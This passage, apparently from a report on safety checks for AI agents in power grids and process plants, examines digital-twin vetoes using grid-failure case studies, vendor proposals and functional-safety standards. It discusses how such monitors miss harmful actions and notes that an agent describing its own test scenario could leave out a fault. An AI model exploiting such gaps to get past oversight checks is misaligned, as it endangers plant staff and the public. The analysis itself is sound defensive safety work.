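A small research reactor at Purdue University, PUR-1, could provide such tests on real equipment. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes a twin that follows the reactor in real time, estimates its state, detects anomalies and forecasts its behaviour, and reports the twin's accuracy and delay over complete operating cycles. The paper leaves autonomous control for later evaluation. In September 2026, Patel reported in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that Purdue engineers had adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, for the first time in the United States.

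## Grid failures that operators' models did not predict

The grid failures described here did not involve AI, but they are relevant because grid operators have long simulated possible failures before deciding what to do, and official investigators later found where the models of real equipment were wrong. Rafy measured a false-pass rate, but the investigators couldn't because they studied only failures.

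Each of the three main cases involves a different gap in the model. Operators' models were missing line outages in Ohio in 2003 and a protection setting in South Australia in 2016. In Texas in 2022, the models that solar plants had submitted did not match how the plants behaved.

### Contingency analysis

Grid operators' usual form of forward simulation is contingency analysis. The software starts from a state estimate, removes one line or generator from the model, recalculates the flows and voltages, and compares them with their limits. It then restores that element and removes the next. If no single loss would violate a limit, the grid is "N-1 secure". In 2003, the operating policies of NERC, the North American reliability body, allowed operators at most 30 minutes to restore N-1 security after losing it.

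A thorough check on an AI agent would apply the proposed action in the model and then test each possible failure, whereas Rafy's guard tests only the action.

### August 2003: line outages missing from the model

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, according to the interim report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). The task force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, traces the blackout's start to the network of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. MISO, the regional coordinator responsible for monitoring that network, normally ran its state estimator every five minutes and used the results for contingency analysis.

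A state estimator needs correct data on which lines are in service. In the power-grid example, two parallel lines share 100 MW in the ratio 60 to 40. If the first line trips, the meters read 0 and 100 MW. A model that still has both lines in service can't fit these readings, because 100 MW on the second line would imply 150 MW on the first. The estimator then gives either a result with a large error or no result.

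This happened to MISO twice in one afternoon:

| Time | On the grid | At MISO |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | A 230-kilovolt line is out of service | The model has the line in service, and the estimate has a large error |
| 13:00–13:07 | | An analyst corrects the model and runs both tools by hand, but forgets to turn the automatic runs back on |
| 13:31 | The 597 MW Eastlake 5 generator trips | |
| 14:02 | The Stuart–Atlanta line trips | The model still has the line in service |
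| 14:40 | | Staff turn the automatic runs back on, but the estimator finds no solution |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line trips | |
| 15:09 | | An operator wrongly says that Stuart–Atlanta is in service |
| about 15:30 | The Hanna–Juniper line trips | A call to the neighbouring coordinator, PJM, reveals the Stuart–Atlanta outage |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line trips | Contingency analysis works again, run by hand |
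| 16:04 | | Both tools are back in automatic operation |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line trips and the cascade begins | |

The Stuart–Atlanta outage had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's network. It mattered only because its absence from the model disabled the estimator.

The investigators later built a model of the eastern grid with more than 43,000 buses and spent thousands of hours matching it to recordings from more than 1,500 places. They tested more than 800 contingencies under the conditions just before the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped, and none broke a limit. After that trip, two of the contingencies would have loaded several lines beyond their emergency ratings. A working contingency analysis could have warned MISO of this almost half an hour before the next major line failed. FirstEnergy was no better informed, because its alarm software had stopped at about 14:14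 and the company didn't routinely run such analyses.

MISO also had a simpler tool that monitored selected groups of lines. Its model still showed Harding–Chamberlin in service, so it predicted no overload if Hanna–Juniper failed. If an agent had proposed at 15:20 to switch off Hanna–Juniper so that a crew could trim nearby trees, a forward-simulation check with this model would have approved the action. In the investigators' simulation, losing Hanna–Juniper pushed another line, Star–Juniper, past its emergency limit.

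The simpler tool was in one respect more dangerous than the failed estimator, because its output looked normal, whereas MISO's staff knew that the estimator had no valid solution. A check can refuse to approve any action when the estimator fails, but that would also have blocked the remedy. The investigators concluded that the blackout might have been averted only by cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron by about 15:46. A check therefore needs an emergency procedure that works without a state estimate.

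Even simple forward calculations could have helped with a different decision that afternoon. At 15:35, the neighbouring utility AEP asked PJM to arrange a 350 MW cut in power transfers to relieve the overloaded Star–South Canton line. Investigators later used a calculator that had been available at the time and found that the cut would have done little for the line.

The investigators' detailed model also had a gap, because power-flow models don't include trees. The Harding–Chamberlin line tripped at only 44% of its rated power because it touched an overgrown tree, but a power-flow model would predict that a line at that load stays in service. Hanna–Juniper and Star–South Canton also touched trees, at 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings. Contingency analysis can still give a warning because it assumes that any line may fail and doesn't need to predict the cause.

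In August 2003, MISO considered its estimator and contingency analysis still under development. It has since completed both and put them into full operation. The Task Force also found that some companies reported outages to a shared database only once a day. NERC was developing a requirement for regular updates, to take effect in summer 2004. The Task Force recommended mandatory and enforceable reliability standards, as ACHR News reported in *Task force issues final report on 2003 blackout* (2004).

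These changes address what went wrong, but completing a tool doesn't prove that it will work when another outage is missing from the model. The absence of a similar blackout is also weak evidence, since blackouts of that size are rare. Operators could test the tools more directly by withholding a line's status during an exercise and timing how long staff take to find the error.

### September 2016: a protection setting missing from the model

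On 28 September 2016, the whole of South Australia lost power, cutting off about 850,000 customers. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) gives the sequence in its final report, *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017):

1. Two tornadoes damaged three transmission lines, and the faults caused six voltage dips within two minutes.
2. Nine wind farms cut their output by a total of 456 MW in less than seven seconds.
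3. More power flowed in from the neighbouring state of Victoria through the Heywood interconnector. About 0.7 seconds after the last wind farm's reduction, a protection scheme disconnected the interconnector.
4. South Australia was left about 1,000 MW short of its 1,826 MW demand. The frequency collapsed and the rest of the system shut down.

Eight of the nine wind farms had a protection setting that limited how many voltage dips their turbines could withstand in two minutes. The turbines withstood each dip until the count reached the limit, then reduced their power. AEMO had not known about the setting because none of the wind-farm simulation models it had received included it, according to InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017). AGL, which owned some of the wind farms, stated that they had performed as designed and met their licence requirements.

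AEMO later simulated what would have happened if the wind farms had not reduced their output. In that simulation, South Australia stayed connected to Victoria and avoided the blackout. A forward-simulation check run before the storm, with the models AEMO had then, would probably have given the same result. If an agent had proposed leaving the wind farms at full output, the proposal could have passed the check even if the check had simulated the loss of all three lines.

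Comparing the action with holding would not have revealed the mistake, because the setting was missing from both rollouts. Suppose the agent had proposed importing less power from Victoria and running more local gas generation before the storm. The model would have predicted no improvement, because it showed the existing arrangement as safe. A rule like the one in the acetone-plant twin, which sends an action only if it is better than holding, could then have wrongly vetoed the proposal.

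Adding the setting to the model is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a wind farm reduces its power at the third dip within two minutes. Two dips have occurred in the past minute, and the rollout simulates one more:

| Model | Dips counted by the end | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| No dip counter | not applicable | stays at full power |
| Dip counter that starts at zero | 1 | stays at full power |
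| Dip counter that starts at the true count | 3 | reduces power |

The present voltages and flows don't reveal the count, so the state estimate has to include the recent history of each device.

The shared setting also made the loss unusually large. A contingency analysis that removes one wind farm at a time would not test the effect of losing eight at once. AEMO recommended considering a new procedure for such "type" risks, in which many generating units of the same model trip together because they share a feature or fault.

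From 3 October 2016, AEMO treated the loss of several wind farms at once as a realistic contingency and limited their combined output. It lifted the limit after the owners raised the number of voltage dips their turbines could withstand. AEMO also limited the flow on the interconnector and required a minimum number of conventional generators to run, so that the frequency would fall more slowly if the interconnector tripped again.

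AEMO considers that the new settings have removed the risk of a repeat, but only if the number of disturbances is no higher than before. A storm that caused more voltage dips could still reach the new limit. The fix also covers only one kind of protection. On 3 March 2017, South Australia had a near miss that began with gas generators. In a speech recorded in South Australian Hansard (2017), the state's Treasurer quoted AEMO's head as saying that in both this event and earlier ones, complex control software caused generators to fail to ride through voltage disturbances, meaning they did not stay connected and keep supplying power. The limits on the interconnector give more general protection because they help regardless of why generation is lost.

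### June 2022: solar plants that did not behave like their models

The disturbance near Odessa, Texas, on 4 June 2022 disconnected far more generation than the original fault required, though it did not cause a blackout. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, describes the event in *2022 Odessa Disturbance Update* (Gravois, 2022). A lightning arrestor failed and connected one of the grid's three phases to ground. Protective equipment cleared the fault within three cycles of the alternating current (0.05 seconds), but by then other plants had begun to disconnect or reduce their output.

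| Generation lost | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Thermal generation disconnected by clearing the fault | 542 |
| A gas plant in South Texas | 309 |
| Solar power at 14 sites | 1,709 |
| Total | 2,560 |

Customers who had agreed to act as emergency reserves automatically cut their demand by 1,116 MW.

Solar plants connect to the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. Software in the inverters and in the plant's central controller monitors the grid and can disconnect the plant or reduce its power. NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), an alert that draws on many such events, names two triggers besides abnormal voltage and frequency: a sudden shift in the timing of the grid's voltage wave, known as a phase-angle jump, and protection on the inverter's direct-current side. NERC also recommends filtering measurements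 or adding a short delay so that a momentary reading does not trip a plant unnecessarily.

According to ESIG's *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?*, none of the affected plants' positive-sequence models could recreate how the plants rode through the fault. Models of this type are common in studies of large grids. They save computation by replacing the three phases with one balanced quantity, which can hide a problem in a single phase. Suppose a fault lowers the voltage on one phase to 10% of normal and leaves the other two at 100%. If the timing of the three waves doesn't change, the positive-sequence voltage is

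(100 + 100 + 10) / 3 = 70%.

An inverter that trips when the voltage on any phase falls below 50% will disconnect, but in the model its voltage is 70%, so it stays connected. Engineers can instead use an electromagnetic transient model, which simulates each phase in detail. That model will predict the trip only if it contains the inverter's actual settings.

Suppose an agent had proposed shutting down a gas plant that afternoon because solar power was plentiful. A safety check might have simulated the action together with a fault near Odessa. If its models assumed that all the other plants would ride through the fault, the simulation would have predicted a loss of 542 MW, when the actual loss was almost five times as large. The action would have passed the check if the remaining reserves could cover 542 MW.

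### Why accurate physics cannot supply a missing trip

Devices trip according to rules that engineers build into them. A wind farm's owner, for example, sets how many voltage dips the turbines will tolerate, and a digital twin can't derive that limit from the physics of the network. A twin that omits the limit will keep the wind farm running in every rollout, however precisely it calculates the voltage. In South Australia, an otherwise perfect network model without these limits would have overestimated generation by 456 MW, a quarter of the state's demand.

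Comparing the twin with past measurements may not expose the gap either. InDaily reported that AEMO found no earlier example anywhere of the dip counter operating as it did in 2016. A model without the counter could match the wind farms' output well until the number of dips reached the limit, just as the reactor twin matched its pump up to 130% speed.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a less clear example. Generators disconnected rapidly there too, but ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control. A model of such an event would need to include how each plant regulates voltage as well as its trip settings.

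When engineers can't obtain a device's trip logic, they can simulate the loss of the device anyway, as AEMO did after the blackout. This protects against unknown settings but causes false vetoes. For example, a check in Texas that simulated every fault as disconnecting 14 solar plants would reject any action that left too little reserve for a 2,560 MW loss, even when all the plants would have stayed connected.

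### Rules for validating grid models

Better information about the equipment would reduce the need for such pessimistic assumptions. The revised terms for MOD-026, one of NERC's standards on generator models, distinguish verification from validation (Texas RE, *Recent Changes Affecting MOD-026-1*, 2025). Verification compares a model's structure and settings with the equipment's documentation, while validation compares the model's predictions with measurements.

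Verification and validation catch different errors. Verification could have found the dip counter in the South Australian turbines if the turbine documents described it. Validation could reveal that a solar plant trips earlier than its model predicts, but only with measurements from a disturbance severe enough to trigger the plant's protection.

NERC has found widespread errors in models of inverter-based plants, such as solar and wind farms. Its *Inverter Based Resource Modeling Deficiencies Aggregated Report* covers ten large disturbances since 2016 in which these plants unexpectedly reduced their output by nearly 15,000 MW in total, about 10,000 MW of it between 2020 and 2024. The number of such plants also grew, so the increase doesn't prove that individual plants became less reliable. Planners' studies had predicted none of the major events, and NERC's own studies could not reproduce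 them afterwards.

NERC at first relied largely on advice. It published ten reports on major events and issued four alerts, but found that plant owners were not following its voluntary recommendations. Many owners also did not have basic information about their equipment readily available. NERC extended the deadline for one data request because so few owners had responded.

On 20 May 2025, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, which lists actions it considers essential. It asked grid companies to:

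- publish detailed requirements for how inverter-based plants should behave during and after a disturbance;
- obtain evidence that each model matches the manufacturer's measurements and the settings installed on site;
- compare the recorded behaviour of plants already in operation with their models, and correct any errors.

NERC asked plant owners to keep models accurate throughout the life of the equipment and specifically warned about firmware updates, which can reset a plant's control settings to the factory defaults. After such a reset, a previously accurate twin could contain the wrong trip settings even though the physical equipment had not changed. A forward-simulation check would have to treat a firmware update as a change to the plant and suspend approvals that depend on the device until someone had confirmed its settings.

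The alert required companies to reply by 18 August 2025 but carries no penalty for failing to take the actions. Binding rules are being developed separately. In October 2023, the US regulator FERC issued Order 901, which directs NERC to close gaps in data sharing, model validation, grid studies and plant performance, according to *IBR and DER Performance*, a page from MRO, one of the regional reliability organisations.

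None of this yet proves that the models now predict trips correctly. Companies responding to the alert report whether they have suitable requirements and procedures, or when they plan to adopt them, and one possible answer is "No Plans to Update". A company could answer yes to every question and still have a wrong setting in one of its models. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance Follow-Up* proposes a check that would provide stronger evidence. Whenever a plant behaved abnormally, grid operators would compare its behaviour with the model its owner submitted, and if the two differed, the owner would have to correct the plant's performance. For a forward-simulation check, the model would also need correcting before the software used it to approve another action.

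## Industrial proposals and government guidance

Companies now sell forward-simulation checks for industrial AI agents, but the public evidence for these products is limited to proposals and demonstrations. AI controllers run parts of a few real plants. Engineers tested these controllers in simulation before deployment and kept the plants' existing protection, but the published accounts do not describe simulating each action before it is carried out.

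### Front-running simulation

The Digital Twin Consortium (2026), an industry body, credits Michael Grieves with originating the digital twin. His *Front Running Simulation* (Grieves, 2026) describes a twin that copies a plant's current state, predicts where the plant is heading and searches for actions that will meet its goals. The twin repeats this cycle at a pace that suits the process, and Grieves suggests every 15 minutes for a production plant.

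The method ranks actions first by how likely they are to meet the goals and then by how much time, energy and material they use. It recommends preventing a breakdown only if prevention costs less than dealing with the consequences. The method is therefore a way of choosing actions, like model predictive control, rather than vetoing them. Grieves accepts that a system acting without a person will need guardrails against highly inappropriate responses, but does not design them.

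In one of the paper's two examples, a refinery's feed turns heavier while a heat exchanger fouls. At 10:15 the simulation predicts that a column's pressure margin will shrink by 2:40 in the afternoon, and the software compares four responses:

| Response | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| More cooling, a sharp change in reflux and a temporary feed cut | Removes the problem quickly, but uses more energy and loses valuable product |
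| 5% less feed | Safe, but misses the day's production target |
| Immediate shutdown to clean the exchanger | Removes the problem, but loses a lot of production |
| Small changes in flows, with cleaning at the next planned stop | Cuts the probability of a bottleneck from 54% to 11% and meets the targets |

The operators choose the last response and the day goes well, but the refinery and its probabilities are hypothetical. The example also assumes that the twin already includes the fouling, which a nominal model would leave out. A 15-minute cycle is too slow for some faults. In the acetone plant, a failed reflux pump caused a trip in 6.9 minutes.

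For urgent cases, Grieves suggests using AI predictions learned from the records of many similar systems, because such predictions are almost instant. Grieves acknowledges that this is risky. The plant would be acting on a prediction that had not been checked by simulation, when there was least time to correct a mistake.

### A demonstration on a plant's twin

In July 2026, the consortium announced a working version of front-running simulation on the digital twin of a hydrocarbon processing plant. EDM Council's *Front-Running Simulation* (2026), the notice for the accompanying webinar, outlines the path of a single action. The plant's feed is turning heavier, and the proposal is to put more heat into a column's reboiler to keep the propane pure. The proposal goes through five stages:

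1. A physics-based model predicts the effect of the extra heat.
2. A causal model represents which variables influence which.
3. The software tests how well a simplified model, tied to plant data, fits.
4. A "safety guardian" applies fixed rules.
5. A confidence tier determines whether the software executes the action, recommends it to an operator or holds it.

The confidence tier improves on a simple pass or veto because a doubtful prediction can still reach a person as advice. But, as with the cavitating pump, a good fit to recent data is weak evidence about an action that takes the plant into conditions outside that data. Here the effect missing from the model could be flooding, in which too much rising vapour stops liquid from flowing down the column.

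The software comes from XMPro, whose chief executive, Pieter van Schalkwyk, gave the demonstration. According to XMPro's *Front-running simulations for governed industrial action*, an agent describes an operating scenario in ordinary language, and the product builds a simulation from validated models of individual units. This saves engineers from building every scenario by hand, but it may let the agent influence its own test. If the agent's description leaves out a leak, the simulation may leave it out too. Valid models of each unit also don't guarantee a valid model of the plant, since a fault in one unit often trips another.

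Neither Grieves's paper nor the consortium's announcement gives any measured results from a real plant. XMPro advertises more than 15 days of autonomous operation in petrochemicals, but that figure doesn't show how often a simulation blocked an action or whether blocking it was correct.

*Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, a February 2026 manifesto by Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, argues more broadly that a separate layer should validate every action an agent proposes, and that digital twins already do this kind of work in production. It cites consortium members' use of twins in hospitals, factories and power plants, but doesn't show that those twins veto agents' actions and gives no data on results.

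They also want operators to be able to restore the complete state in which an agent made any decision. These records could supply some of the missing evidence, because engineers could count false passes by comparing the prediction behind each approved action with what the plant then did. They could not count false vetoes this way, because blocked actions are never carried out.

### Data centres and automated laboratories

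Proposals for data centres apply the same idea to computing work, cooling and power. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (Cruzes, 2026) describes software that decides where computing jobs run and how their data travels. The software can't exceed its carbon, water or power limits, even to improve performance. Every configuration change must pass a test in a digital twin before it takes effect, and a plan that fails can go back to the optimiser with tighter constraints.

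Suppose a site's permit allows it to use 365,000 cubic metres of water a year, and it has used 219,000 by 1 July. A new plan would use 1,000 cubic metres a day. A six-hour rollout shows 250 cubic metres of use and no broken limit, but the yearly allowance would run out in late November. The check therefore needs a yearly budget as well as a rollout. The remaining 146,000 cubic metres have to last 184 days, so the optimiser should compute a new plan with a limit of about 793 cubic metres a day.

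Other limits need a much faster check. Cruzes's *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a companion tutorial, explains that thousands of processors training a model together cause large, rapid swings in power and heat. A twin that updates every few minutes could miss these swings.

A data centre has an easier fallback than a reactor because it can often delay or refuse work. Cruzes treats the lack of a feasible plan as a sign that the site needs less work or more infrastructure. The evidence so far comes from analysing scenarios, not from running a data centre.

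For automated laboratories, *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes treating each physical operation like a database transaction. The software reserves the equipment, records its state, simulates the operation on a twin and tests the result against safety limits. It then carries out the operation under monitoring and confirms the final state. A failure at any stage aborts the operation. Reserving the equipment stops other commands from changing it during the check, but this solves only part of the delay problem seen on the heater rig, because a hot vessel can still get hotter in that time.

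### Checking against plant drawings

The Autonomous Action Execution framework uses fixed verification rules instead of a dynamic simulation. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) limits the language model to observing the plant and proposing actions. Deterministic software, which always returns the same result for the same input, decides whether a proposed action goes ahead.

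This software treats the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram as a network and traces the connections through it. It checks whether the equipment in a proposal exists, whether the plant can operate it, whether the action is consistent with the position a device takes when it fails, and what lies downstream. It also applies a list of forbidden actions for each scenario.

Schall tested the framework on five synthetic scenarios, three of them based on the Tennessee Eastman process. In a test with 43 specially written proposals, the software caught every error of the kinds it covers. In another 50 runs, language models proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, and the software again caught every invalid proposal in those categories.

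The qualification about categories matters because rules should catch the errors engineers wrote them to catch. A drawing shows that a drum feeds a pump, but not how quickly the drum will empty. Such checks would probably have allowed the setpoint change that worsened the acetone plant's leak, unless a rule specifically forbade it.

Like the written rules in the acetone plant, these checks avoid the errors of a dynamic model, but they depend on accurate drawings. If a crew has rerouted a pipe and nobody has updated the diagram, the software will trace the wrong path. MISO's tools had a similar problem in 2003, when their model showed tripped lines as still in service.

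### AI controllers in service

The clearest example of AI control in routine use is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. A reinforcement-learning program from the automation company Yokogawa, not a language model, controls a distillation column there. It sets two valves that operators previously adjusted by hand because conventional automation had not worked.

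Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how engineers built a model of the plant and let the program learn on it. They then refined the result with plant data and the staff's knowledge, while operators entered the program's recommended valve settings themselves. The program controlled the valves directly only after these steps, for 35 days in January and February 2022. Yokogawa revised the program after a maintenance shutdown, and it went back into service that April.

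Yokogawa says the controller cut steam use by 40% and stabilised the process. Plant staff said that they could stop the AI and return to normal control at any time, and that the plant kept its safety instrumentation. During the trial, several operators rang a manager to ask whether they should stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

A larger installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI agents control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports preliminary reductions of 10% to 15% in amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and steam use, and about 5% in power use. Before deployment, Yokogawa again built a simulator to train and evaluate the agents. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone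 at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*, the tests covered a wide range of disturbances, and the plant's interlocks stayed intact.

In both plants, the simulator was described as a tool for training and testing the controller before it went into service, not for checking each action. Testing in advance causes no delay during operation and can cover thousands of situations, including ones too dangerous to try on the plant. But it can't include a fault that nobody thought of, and a controller trained in a simulator may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. The staged introduction at Yokkaichi helped with the second problem because operators could see the program's recommendations for the real column before it had any control.

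Checking each action may also be impractical for controllers this close to the equipment. If the program made one decision a minute, it would have made 50,400 in 35 days. The twin-based check in the acetone plant took about two minutes per decision with GPT-5 nano, about twice that interval.

Yokogawa's Japanese press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of its CENTUM control system with built-in AI functions, on sale from 19 November 2026.

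### Government guidance

In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries published joint, non-binding principles for AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment.

The agencies hold people responsible for functional safety and want a person involved in critical decisions. They warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to run a plant without it. They advise companies to test AI systems away from the live plant first, to keep validating them afterwards, and to make sure a failed AI system doesn't disrupt operations. They also say that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these environments.

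By that standard, a second language model acting as judge is a poor safety check. A numerical simulation with a fixed veto rule fits the advice better, as long as no language model can alter the simulation or overrule the veto.

Human approval is an independent check only if the operator has evidence besides the twin's prediction, such as readings from separate instruments, and enough time to use it. An operator who sees only the prediction will probably accept the same false pass as the software.

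### Whether a veto counts as a protective layer

IEC 61511, the international functional-safety standard for the process industries, governs how much credit engineers may give each layer of protection. A layer earns credit for reducing the frequency of a specific accident. It must be testable and independent of both whatever starts the accident and the other layers that engineers count. The standard limits the credit for a layer in the ordinary control system to a factor of ten, so engineers must assume that the layer fails in at least one case in ten.

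Suppose that once a year an agent proposes a command that could cause a serious accident, and the company will accept one such accident every 1,000 years. Without credit for the digital twin's veto, the safety instrumented system may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Crediting the veto with a tenfold risk reduction raises that limit to one failure in 100 demands, so the company can install a less reliable and probably cheaper system.

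That credit is dangerous if the twin is wrong. Rafy's false-pass rates come from a power grid, which this standard doesn't cover, but they show the size of the problem. The last column assumes that the company took the credit and installed the less reliable system:

| Error in the model's line ratings | Harmful actions passed | Actual risk reduction | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
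| 5% | 10.24% | 9.8 times | 977 years |
| 10% | 16.85% | 5.9 times | 593 years |
| 20% | 30.09% | 3.3 times | 332 years |

The calculation also assumes that the veto and the safety system fail independently, which they would not if they shared a faulty sensor. Sharing a model or state estimate with the agent would likewise make the veto less independent.

Testing could establish how often a check fails, but the published experiments are far from doing so for a real plant. If a check blocked all of 29 independent harmful proposals, engineers could be 95% confident that it passes fewer than one in ten. To show that it passes fewer than one in 100, it would have to block all of 299. In these tests, the proposals would have to resemble those the agent actually makes, and the plant would have to differ from its twin as much as it does in service.

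Even then, the result would apply only to the version of the twin that engineers tested. Functional-safety practice requires them to assess each change to a protective system and retest the system where necessary. A twin that updates its own parameters every day changes faster than that process allows. Engineers could freeze the version used for the veto and approve each update separately, but the frozen twin would become less accurate as the plant changed between updates.

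On present evidence, a twin-based veto shouldn't count as a protection layer under IEC 61511. It can reduce how often an agent's mistakes require the safety instrumented system to act, but engineers should design that system as if the veto did not exist.
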